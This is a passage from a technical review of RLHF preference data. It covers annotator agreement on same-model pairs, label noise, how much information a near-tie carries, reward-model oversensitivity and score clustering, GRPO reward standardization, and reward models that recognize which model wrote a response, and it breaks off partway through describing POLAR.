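*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on roughly 320 comparisons. These comparisons came from a pool in which one underlying language model had written nearly all the responses, though a reward model had picked some of them as the best of several samples. The researchers suspected that the 320 were unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

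### Does the source itself matter?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* comes closest to comparing sources directly. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries from the same model trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time when they compared a human-written summary with one from a supervised model, trained only to imitate human summaries.

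About half of the apparent 15-point effect of the source has nothing to do with whether one source or two produced the responses. The 65% figure comes from same-model pairs, but on pairs sampled from a single supervised model, the researchers agreed 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the supervised model's pairs, which is no worse than the estimated 73% for the training data as a whole, where only about 41% of pairs were same-model.

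The size of the gap could explain this more simply. If every pair of a given type had the same gap, agreement rates of 65%, 73% and 80% would correspond to gaps of about 1.2, 1.7 and 2.1. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high-scoring responses, which probably makes its samples closer in quality.

A clean test would keep the annotators, prompts and reward gaps the same and vary only whether one model or two wrote the responses. No published study appears to have done this. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same level of agreement in both cases, because it assumes that agreement depends only on the reward gap. That prediction could be wrong, because when two responses share most of their text, annotators might easily spot the one real difference, or they might skim.

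Comparing agreement rates from separate datasets can't replace this test, because too much else changes, including the annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not gone through the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

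How ties are counted can matter even more. Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement between experts when a tie from one and a preference from the other count as a disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient rule. (They describe the rule as half credit for such cases, but that could give at most 77.5%, so the actual rule must have been more generous.) In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas from different AI systems, human annotators gave the same label on 44% of the pairs but contradicted each other on only 10%.

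### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Two public datasets have several labels on every pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that four annotators label each pair, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. About 26% of the labels are ties. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who score each response separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

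*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more heavily, as 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. As a rough guide, two annotators choosing between two equally common labels would have a kappa of 0.26 if they agreed 63% of the time.

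All these figures pool the pairs regardless of which models wrote the responses, so none is an estimate for same-model pairs. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter.

Zhang and colleagues take their results as evidence that disagreement is not simple noise. The 39% by itself is weak evidence, because four independent annotators with identical standards would split on 40% of pairs at a reward gap of 2, before allowing for ties. Better evidence comes from pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, because near-ties should rarely produce strong preferences in both directions. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

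To find out what people disagreed about, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and assigned causes to them. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Kind of cause | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
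| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences because style and ambiguous prompts appear far more often than errors. But they inferred the causes from the texts rather than asking the annotators. Two responses can differ in length even if length didn't affect anyone's choice. Their conclusion would be more convincing if the same annotators consistently chose the shorter response across many pairs.

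Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank whole reports and rate particular qualities of them. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to citations. This shows that stable differences exist, but five experts are too few to tell us much about how common they are.

Agreement can also rise when the question gets narrower. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the original disagreement was evidently about how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Responses sampled from one model may share a length, a format and a stance, so a same-model dataset can leave out things that people disagree about.

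### Coin flips, random clicking and firm camps

A 50/50 vote can mean that the two responses are about equally good and each annotator's choice is close to a coin flip. It can also mean that the annotators aren't reading, or that half of them firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. If each person votes only once, we can't tell these cases apart, however many people vote. A randomly chosen annotator picks the first response with probability 0.5 in every case, so an 11–11 split fits each equally well.

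Asking the same people again helps to tell them apart. Let $q$ be the chance that a particular annotator picks the first response on any one occasion, and let $m$ be the average of $q$ over all annotators. If the two answers are independent, the agreement rates are

$$A_{\text{two people}} = 1 - 2m(1-m), \qquad A_{\text{same person twice}} = 1 - 2m(1-m) + 2\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

The difference between the two rates is twice the variance of $q$, which measures how much people's leanings really differ. It is zero if everyone is flipping the same coin. Obvious pairs, where one response is plainly better, then separate close calls from random clicking:

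| Reason for a 50/50 vote | Two people, this pair | Same person twice, this pair | Two people, an obvious pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 50% | 50% | near 100% |
| Random clicking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two equal, firm camps | 50% | 100% | near 100% |

Real cases will usually be mixtures. If half the annotators pick the first response 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, two randomly chosen annotators agree 50% of the time, while a single annotator repeats their own choice 68% of the time. Occasional inattention also lowers agreement. If everyone clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs, agreement on obvious pairs falls from 100% to 82%.

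Few preference datasets include repeated labels, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance. In some of the other 32% of cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

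One model wrote both responses in each pair, but it had access to the user's stored memories for only one of them, so these were not strictly same-model pairs. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare with the 68%. Still, under the formula, if people match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, different people with similar reliability can't be expected to match each other more often on the same pairs.

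Language models used as judges are also inconsistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model tested gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. If the model had only two verdicts to choose from, two runs would match about 74% of the time on average.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice were more likely to disagree. The first finding suggests that some disagreement comes from careless reading. The disagreement in the second seems to come more from close calls, since people who keep switching between two responses are paying attention and still can't decide.

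Repeat labeling can make people look more consistent than they are, because they may remember their first answer. Someone who always picks the response on the left will also appear to have firm views unless the order changes. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developers meant something else. Two groups that each answer consistently may therefore differ in how they read the instructions rather than in what they value.

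Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had given the same response clearly different scores on separate occasions. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57% of these cases. For example, one annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how often annotators in general lack an opinion.

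They also tested the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators, using a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not behave like random error that averages out.

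The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Filtering changes whose opinions count, and someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the 13 points. The ratings are also of single prompts, so the 18.6% can't be applied to choices between two responses. A more basic risk with same-model pairs is that filtering removes careful annotators, who will often answer a close call differently the second time.

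## What does a reward model learn from near-identical responses?

If two responses are equally good, careful annotators are equally likely to prefer either one, so each label is random. With enough of these labels, a reward model will give both responses the same score, as it should. But a flexible model with limited data can also learn chance patterns in its training labels.

### Coin-flip labels

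Suppose $n$ annotators label one pair and $k$ of them prefer the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that makes these labels most probable is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$$

When every label is a coin flip, $k/n$ approaches one half as labels accumulate, and the fitted gap approaches zero. Chance typically moves the gap from zero by about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000. If a reward model starts with a gap of 2 between equally good responses, training on coin-flip labels shrinks it, because the average loss is 1.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.69 at a gap of zero.

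Most pairs get only one label, though, so $k$ is 0 or 1 and the best-fitting gap is infinite. A model that could fit each pair separately would keep raising the winner's score, pushing the predicted win probability toward 1 even though the label was a coin flip.

Features shared across many pairs normally keep a reward model from fitting random labels. If politeness varies in thousands of pairs, a single weight on politeness has to fit all their labels, and the random ones average out. But a model with enough features can fit every label. A linear reward model with 1,000 features can fit any labels on 1,000 pairs if the pairs' feature differences are linearly independent. Reward models built from language models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. If the winning responses happened to contain more semicolons, such a model may reward semicolons in new responses too.

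In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 artificial comparisons, then measured how much true reward was lost by following each network's scores. The loss first fell as the networks grew, because small networks couldn't represent the true reward, then rose again past a certain size, which they attribute to error from the finite sample. A broad range of sizes in between did about equally well, so avoiding memorized noise doesn't require choosing a size precisely.

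Reward models trained on real preference data show a mixture of learning and overfitting. Wang and colleagues used ten reward models to estimate the gap between the responses in each of Anthropic's pairs. They then split the training data into ten groups by estimated gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two groups with gaps near zero had about 50% accuracy on held-out pairs, so whatever they learned from those pairs did not generalize. Models trained on the two groups with the lowest estimated gaps, where the original ten models tended to contradict the labels, did worse than chance. Reversing the labels in those groups improved the resulting models.

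Reward models don't memorize every training label, however. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though all ten had trained on the opposite label. Models can also overfit to pairs that aren't close calls. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, its training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose. They think it learned surface patterns that happened to separate the obvious pairs.

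### The information in one pair

Even a perfectly fitted model can learn only so much from a close call between similar texts. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses in some relevant feature, such as the number of errors avoided, and let $w$ be the weight that annotators give it. The first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(wz)$. Writing $y = 1$ if it wins and $y = 0$ if it loses, the log-likelihood of the label and its slope with respect to $w$ are

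$$\ell(w) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = (y-p)\,z$$

The variance of this slope is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate a parameter:

$$I(w) = p(1-p)\,z^2$$

Information from independent pairs adds up, and the standard error of the estimated weight is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a true weight of 1, the formula gives:

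| Difference $z$ | Chance that the better response wins | Information in one pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | about 10,100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | about 240 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 | about 600 |

A pair with a difference of 2 provides about as much information as 42 pairs with a difference of 0.2. The information per pair peaks at a difference of about 2.4, then declines because the outcome becomes so predictable that observing it adds little.

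When the difference between two responses is small, $p(1-p)$ is close to one quarter, so halving the difference cuts the information to about a quarter. The average information in a same-model pair is about $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/2$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the within-model variance of the feature. In Haase and colleagues' data on originality, the expected squared difference was about six times larger for cross-model pairs than for same-model pairs. If those differences were small, a cross-model pair would carry about six times as much information about how much people value originality. But the two models would also differ in other ways, and a reward model may learn to recognize those differences instead.

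A label that is close to a coin flip can still be informative if the responses differ. Suppose accuracy and clarity each have a true weight of 1, and one response is 2 units more accurate but 2 units less clear than the other. Their total scores are equal, so the vote should split evenly. If the weight on clarity is already known, the pair's information about the weight on accuracy is $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$, more than any pair that differs only in accuracy can provide. Two near-copies that are equally clear and differ by only 0.1 in accuracy also split the vote almost evenly, but they provide only about 0.0025, or 1/400 as much information.

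A pair of very different but equally good texts mainly shows how annotators trade one quality against another. Other pairs are needed to determine how large the reward model's weights on those qualities should be, because these two texts would get equal rewards whether both weights were 1 or both were 3. But discarding every pair with a divided vote would remove much of the evidence about trade-offs along with the near-copies.

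### Experiments with noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested noisy labels using only pairs of responses from the same model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 new responses, and had the large model score the picks.

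With clean labels, the best score each small model could achieve grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. To add noise, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The best scores still followed the same trend, but less closely. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation in the best score, down from 99.2% with clean labels.

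Those percentages describe how well the curve fits, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward. Aouad and colleagues hypothesize that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend emerges as cleanly. Their proof for noisy labels relies on comparing every response in a set with every other and ranking them by their share of wins, which averages out the noise in each response's labels. In the experiment, each response appeared only once, so any averaging had to come from features that many responses shared.

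*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an older experiment, found more damage. Its training pairs also came from one model, which produced eight responses per prompt. The study trained that model with DPO and measured how often the result beat the starting model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the comparisons with 45% of the labels wrong, but it lost to the starting model when the labels were completely random.

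Gao and colleagues tested several kinds of label noise, including one that reversed each label with the same probability and another that followed the Bradley–Terry model and so mostly affected close calls. At equal noise rates, the two did similar harm. The researchers then kept only pairs where the better response was predicted to win with at least 80% probability, which removed more than half the data. This helped when the errors were concentrated in close calls, but not when they were uniform, because the clear pairs then contained just as large a share of errors as the close ones. The filter also relied on the same reward model that defined the correct labels, which a developer working with human preferences wouldn't have.

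Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion about large gaps. They calculated how far the loss on a finite dataset tends to stray from its expected value and found that it strays less when reward differences are larger and more consistent. In tests on three open models, filtering by the size of the difference improved reward models and the language models trained with them. These results support removing near-ties, but they don't show that larger gaps are always better. The information in a pair eventually declines as its gap grows, and Wang and colleagues found that the tenth of the data with the largest gaps was not the best tenth to train on.

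In one test of their simulation, Luo and colleagues made some labels ambiguous but kept the true rewards the same. In 10% to 80% of the pairs, they replaced the better response's chance of winning with a random value between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous labels grew, choices became worse and less predictable. In these pairs, however, the annotators in effect missed a real difference. Near-identical responses may differ little in the first place, so the same labels would do less harm.

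Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained small reward networks on comparisons of simulated robot movements, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. Even with clean labels, the reward network for a reaching task ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun because speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data.

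Label noise made this worse. Tien and colleagues tried several kinds, including Bradley–Terry noise and random reversal of 10% of labels. Accuracy on test pairs stayed high while the robots' performance fell sharply. In one comparison, reward networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behavior than networks with 98.5%. By a standard measure of distance between rewards, noisy labels brought the learned reward closer to the true one on the training data but further from it in the situations the robots ended up in.

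### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments optimized the learned reward in different ways. Aouad and colleagues used it to choose among responses that the original model had already written, so even a poor reward model couldn't produce a strange new kind of text. The robots in the 2022 study could move far from the behavior in the training data, and small errors in the reward that had never mattered on that data could then matter. Reinforcement learning on a language model can also move the policy away from the training pairs, so high accuracy on those pairs doesn't guarantee that the reward will remain reliable.

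The number of distinct examples also matters. The largest robot dataset had 52,326 comparisons, which is the number of possible pairs among 324 movements. That many labels can average out annotator errors, but they can't remove an accidental correlation between speed and success among the movements. Aouad and colleagues had up to 600,000 different responses and trained on each comparison once. They didn't test additional passes, which would have given their reward models more opportunity to memorize particular labels.

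The location of the errors matters too. Bradley–Terry noise mostly reverses labels on close calls, where picking the worse response costs little. Random errors also affect obvious pairs, which would otherwise be highly informative. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, the probability of observing a win becomes $p' = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)p$ and the information in a pair becomes

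$$I_\epsilon(w) = \frac{(1-2\epsilon)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{p'(1-p')}\,z^2$$

With 10% of labels reversed, a pair with a difference of 0.2 provides about 36% less information, and a pair with a difference of 2 provides about 57% less, falling from 0.42 to 0.18. A standard reward model that doesn't account for the reversals will also estimate the difference of 2 as about 1.4. Corrected loss functions can undo some of this distortion, but they can't restore the lost information.

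At equal noise rates, the two kinds of error therefore damage different parts of the dataset, which may be why Gao and colleagues saw similar harm overall. The 33.6% in one study and the 10% in another are not on a common scale, and a noise rate alone doesn't predict how well training will go.

### Different scores for equally good responses

A reward model can rank good responses above bad ones and still be unreliable among the good ones. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who didn't win that year, got −18.8.

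Viswanathan and colleagues call this oversensitivity. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly miss it because they ask whether a better response scores above a worse one. To measure it, they assume that the responses to a prompt fall into classes of equal usefulness. Let $u(a)$ be the class of response $a$, $r(a)$ its score, and $\epsilon$ a tolerance below which a score difference counts as a tie. They define two quantities:

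$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Discriminative ability, $D$, is the chance that a reward model scores the better of two responses clearly higher. Specificity is the chance that it gives two equally good responses nearly the same score, and oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

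A simple model shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose neighboring classes are one unit apart on average and each response's score also contains a spurious amount, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The classes never overlap, so the reward model always ranks a better response higher. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the formulas for neighboring classes become

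$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2, \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. Raising the tolerance improves specificity but makes the model miss some real differences, and the average of the two measures never exceeds five sixths. If there are only two classes, both measures reach 100% when each score is replaced with 0 or 1, depending on which side of the midpoint between the classes it falls.

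Real scores overlap and nobody knows where the midpoint is. The proposed remedy therefore estimates which scores are too close to distinguish:

1. The reward model scores each response four times while dropout randomly switches off 2% of its units. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses, a formula based on the normal distribution gives the probability that their true scores lie within a chosen distance of each other.
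3. A clustering algorithm groups responses so that this probability is above a chosen threshold for every pair in a group.
4. Each group gets a whole number according to the rank of its average score, and every response in the group receives that number as its reward.

The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it makes reinforcement learning about 15% slower. The distance and the threshold need tuning, which Viswanathan and colleagues did separately for different reward models, using 13 prompts they wrote themselves.

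### What clustering changes

The method was tested on the part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, where prompts have multiple correct answers. All correct answers to a prompt counted as equally good, and all incorrect ones as equally bad. Two scores counted as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original scores | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, original scores | Specificity, clustered |
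|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

All four models separated correct from incorrect answers well, but each gave clearly different scores to the two answers in more than half of the pairs where both were equally good. Averaging the four dropout scores left specificity about the same or lower. This suggests that many of the unwanted differences are systematic preferences of the reward model, since averaging would have removed random noise.

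Clustering always raised specificity, but with losses elsewhere that ranged from small to considerable. GRM lost more than 14 points of discriminative ability. On a stricter test, which requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5%. Skywork V1's improvement in specificity is also uncertain, because its specificity was only 43.6% with the same four runs in a separate check of the number of dropout runs.

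Two further experiments tested whether oversensitivity matters in training. In the first, Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data in which most pairs contrasted a response that followed instructions with one that didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the two responses were equally correct and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". They trained reward models on each mixture, then used those models for reinforcement learning.

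With 20% hedging pairs, the language model trained on the original rewards learned to hedge everywhere and eventually became worse at following instructions. Its first answer to a riddle was "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and it later put "possibly" into almost every clause. With clustered rewards, it settled on a plain answer. The original rewards still did some harm with 10% hedging pairs, but much less.

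These labels favored hedging every time, so they weren't random. The experiment shows that a consistent way of breaking ties can dominate training even when it affects a small minority of pairs. Random labels would favor no feature on average. In a finite dataset they will still favor some features by chance, but the experiment doesn't show how strong that effect would be.

The last experiment used the four existing reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B on 60,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. It compared clustered with original rewards for each reward model on three tests of mathematics and instruction following, at two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Clustered rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that clustering never does harm, because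 each setting had only three runs and all the results come from one language model. One clustered run with Skywork V2 failed badly, answering example questions from the prompt instead of the real one, although runs with the original rewards sometimes failed in the same way.

### Standardizing rewards within a group

Small score differences matter more when the training algorithm rescales them. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in these experiments, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group. In its usual form, the comparison is

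$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. The result $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Take two prompts with four responses each:

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical responses | 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
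| Very different responses | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.24 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The second group's reward differences are 200 times larger, but the two groups' advantages are identical. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response in the first group would beat the worst only 50.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the information that distinguishes a near-tie from an obvious difference. Subtracting the average without dividing would keep the first group's advantages between −0.015 and 0.015.

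Not every near-tie pushes the model in a harmful direction. Score differences of 0.01 that come from unrelated random variation will favor different features on different prompts and partly cancel. But if the reward model consistently scores hedged responses slightly higher, standardization can make that small bias count as much as a large difference in quality wherever the responses are otherwise equally good.

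Clustering can stop this by giving all four near-identical responses the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the group has no effect on the reward part of the update. But if the algorithm puts three responses in one cluster and the fourth in the next cluster up, their rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 2. The advantages become −0.58 for each of the three and 1.73 for the fourth, which is larger than any in the original group. Clustering makes these false differences less frequent, but the ones that remain still get full weight.

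## Can a reward model that tells models apart also rank one model's responses?

When the two responses in a pair come from different models, a reward model can often predict the label without assessing the quality of either one. If one model usually gives the better answer, the reward model only needs to recognize that model's style. Recognizing style doesn't help it rank two responses sampled from the same model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the general point that the source of the rejected response determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

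### How a source detector can score 70%

Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test set compare the same stronger and weaker model, and annotators prefer the stronger model's response in 75% of them. The other 20% are same-model pairs. A reward model that recognizes the stronger model and knows nothing else has an expected accuracy of

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

Another reward model might ignore the source, judge each response on its merits and also score 70%:

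| Pairs | Share of test set | Source detector | Judge of individual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Same-model | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model can rank one model's responses or only tell models apart, so developers should report accuracy separately for same-model and cross-model pairs. They also need enough same-model pairs to measure that accuracy precisely. A test set of 1,000 pairs would have only 200 same-model pairs, and the standard error on those would be about 3.5 points, so a score of 55% would be consistent with guessing. Noisy labels also limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. If every same-model pair had a reward gap of 0.5, even a perfect reward model would match only 62% of the labels.

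Some datasets contain no same-model pairs. Developers can then test the reward model on the cross-model pairs that the weaker model won. A reward model that only recognizes which model wrote each response will favor the stronger model and get all of these pairs wrong.

A source detector learns only the stable difference between the models and nothing about sampling variation. Relying on the source is partly reasonable, because a response's source is evidence of its quality when nothing else is known. But the stable difference is absent when one model wrote both responses, so the detector has no basis for ranking them. A new model's style may also be linked to quality in a different way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the problem in terms of such a change of generator. If a different model wrote the answers, the features that determine quality would still do so,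 but the correlation between quality and features such as formatting could disappear.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a small artificial task in which a reward model apparently learned such a shortcut. The task was to find the odd one out among five foods, four of which belonged to one category. If the four are always fruits in training, the food that isn't a fruit is always the right answer. On other categories, reward models trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

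A shortcut can reduce a reward model's training loss even if it doesn't always work. In the 70% example, giving the stronger model's responses a bonus of 1.1 lowers the average Bradley–Terry loss from 0.69 to 0.59.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *V0* for value models, which predict whether a language model will solve a new prompt. Their value model takes as input a record of the language model's successes and failures on earlier prompts. If language models differ in strength, the value model can lower its loss by estimating their strength from the record and ignoring the new prompt. To counter this, they add a loss that compares two prompts attempted by the same language model, one solved and one failed. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any bonus for that model's overall strength.

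The same cancellation happens in preference data, because adding a constant to the score of every response from model A doesn't change the reward gap between any two of them. Same-model pairs therefore can neither teach a reward model to favor A nor remove a bonus it learned from cross-model pairs. This holds exactly only if the bonus is constant. If the reward model recognizes A by its bulleted lists, and only some of A's responses have them, labels on same-model pairs will affect how much it rewards lists.

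### Do reward models recognize sources?

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor the language model they were built from. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight models and had reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank them. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model or model family somewhat higher than the other groups did. Differences in text quality can't explain this, because all the groups scored the same texts.

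Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which include responses from a Tulu model, favored Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on another dataset did. This is consistent with reward models learning to recognize sources from preference labels, but they may also have learned to value qualities that Tulu's responses happen to have.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style more directly. They took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and computed how probable each response was under each of ten language models. For a given model $m$, their measure is

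$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m$ is the log probability of the response under model $m$, divided by its length in bytes. A high value means that the text is unusually typical of $m$ compared with the other nine models. The researchers then correlated this value with the scores from five reward models.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The highest corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

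Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models favor or penalize particular models' styles. That is plausible, but they didn't hold quality constant, and text typical of Qwen 2.5 may be better than text typical of an older model such as Llama 2. They also pooled responses to different prompts, which can inflate a correlation. In their own work on length, the average correlation between reward and length on one benchmark was 0.316 across all responses but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. The correlations with style might shrink similarly if they were measured within prompts.

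Malik and colleagues also found some evidence that reward models don't rely heavily on which model wrote an answer. On factual questions, they compared sets of four answers from one model with sets that mixed models. If reward models mostly relied on knowing which models are more accurate, the single-model sets should have been harder. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different kinds of set had correlations above 0.85.

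However, each set had one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and some of the errors came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Ranking two ordinary samples of similar quality would be a harder test. No study here compares the same reward models on same-model and cross-model pairs with equal reward gaps. That comparison would show how much of their accuracy depends on whether the responses come from different models.

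### POLAR: from telling models apart to ranking one model's responses

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) made source recognition a deliberate stage of training in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR, starts from the relation between reward and policy that underlies DPO. They take this relation to mean that a reward model can work by measuring the difference between two policies.

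An ordinary reward model scores one response to a prompt. POLAR receives a prompt $p$, a reference response and a candidate response, and returns a single score for how well the candidate matches the reference. Training and use proceed as follows:

1. For each pretraining prompt, one language model from a large pool writes two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model writes $b$. Nobody has to label them.
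2. With $a_1$ as the reference, pretraining teaches the reward model to score $a_2$ above $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(p,a_1,a_2) - r(p,a_1,b)\big)\big]$$

3. For fine-tuning, one language model writes three responses to a prompt, and people rank them from best to worst as $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$.
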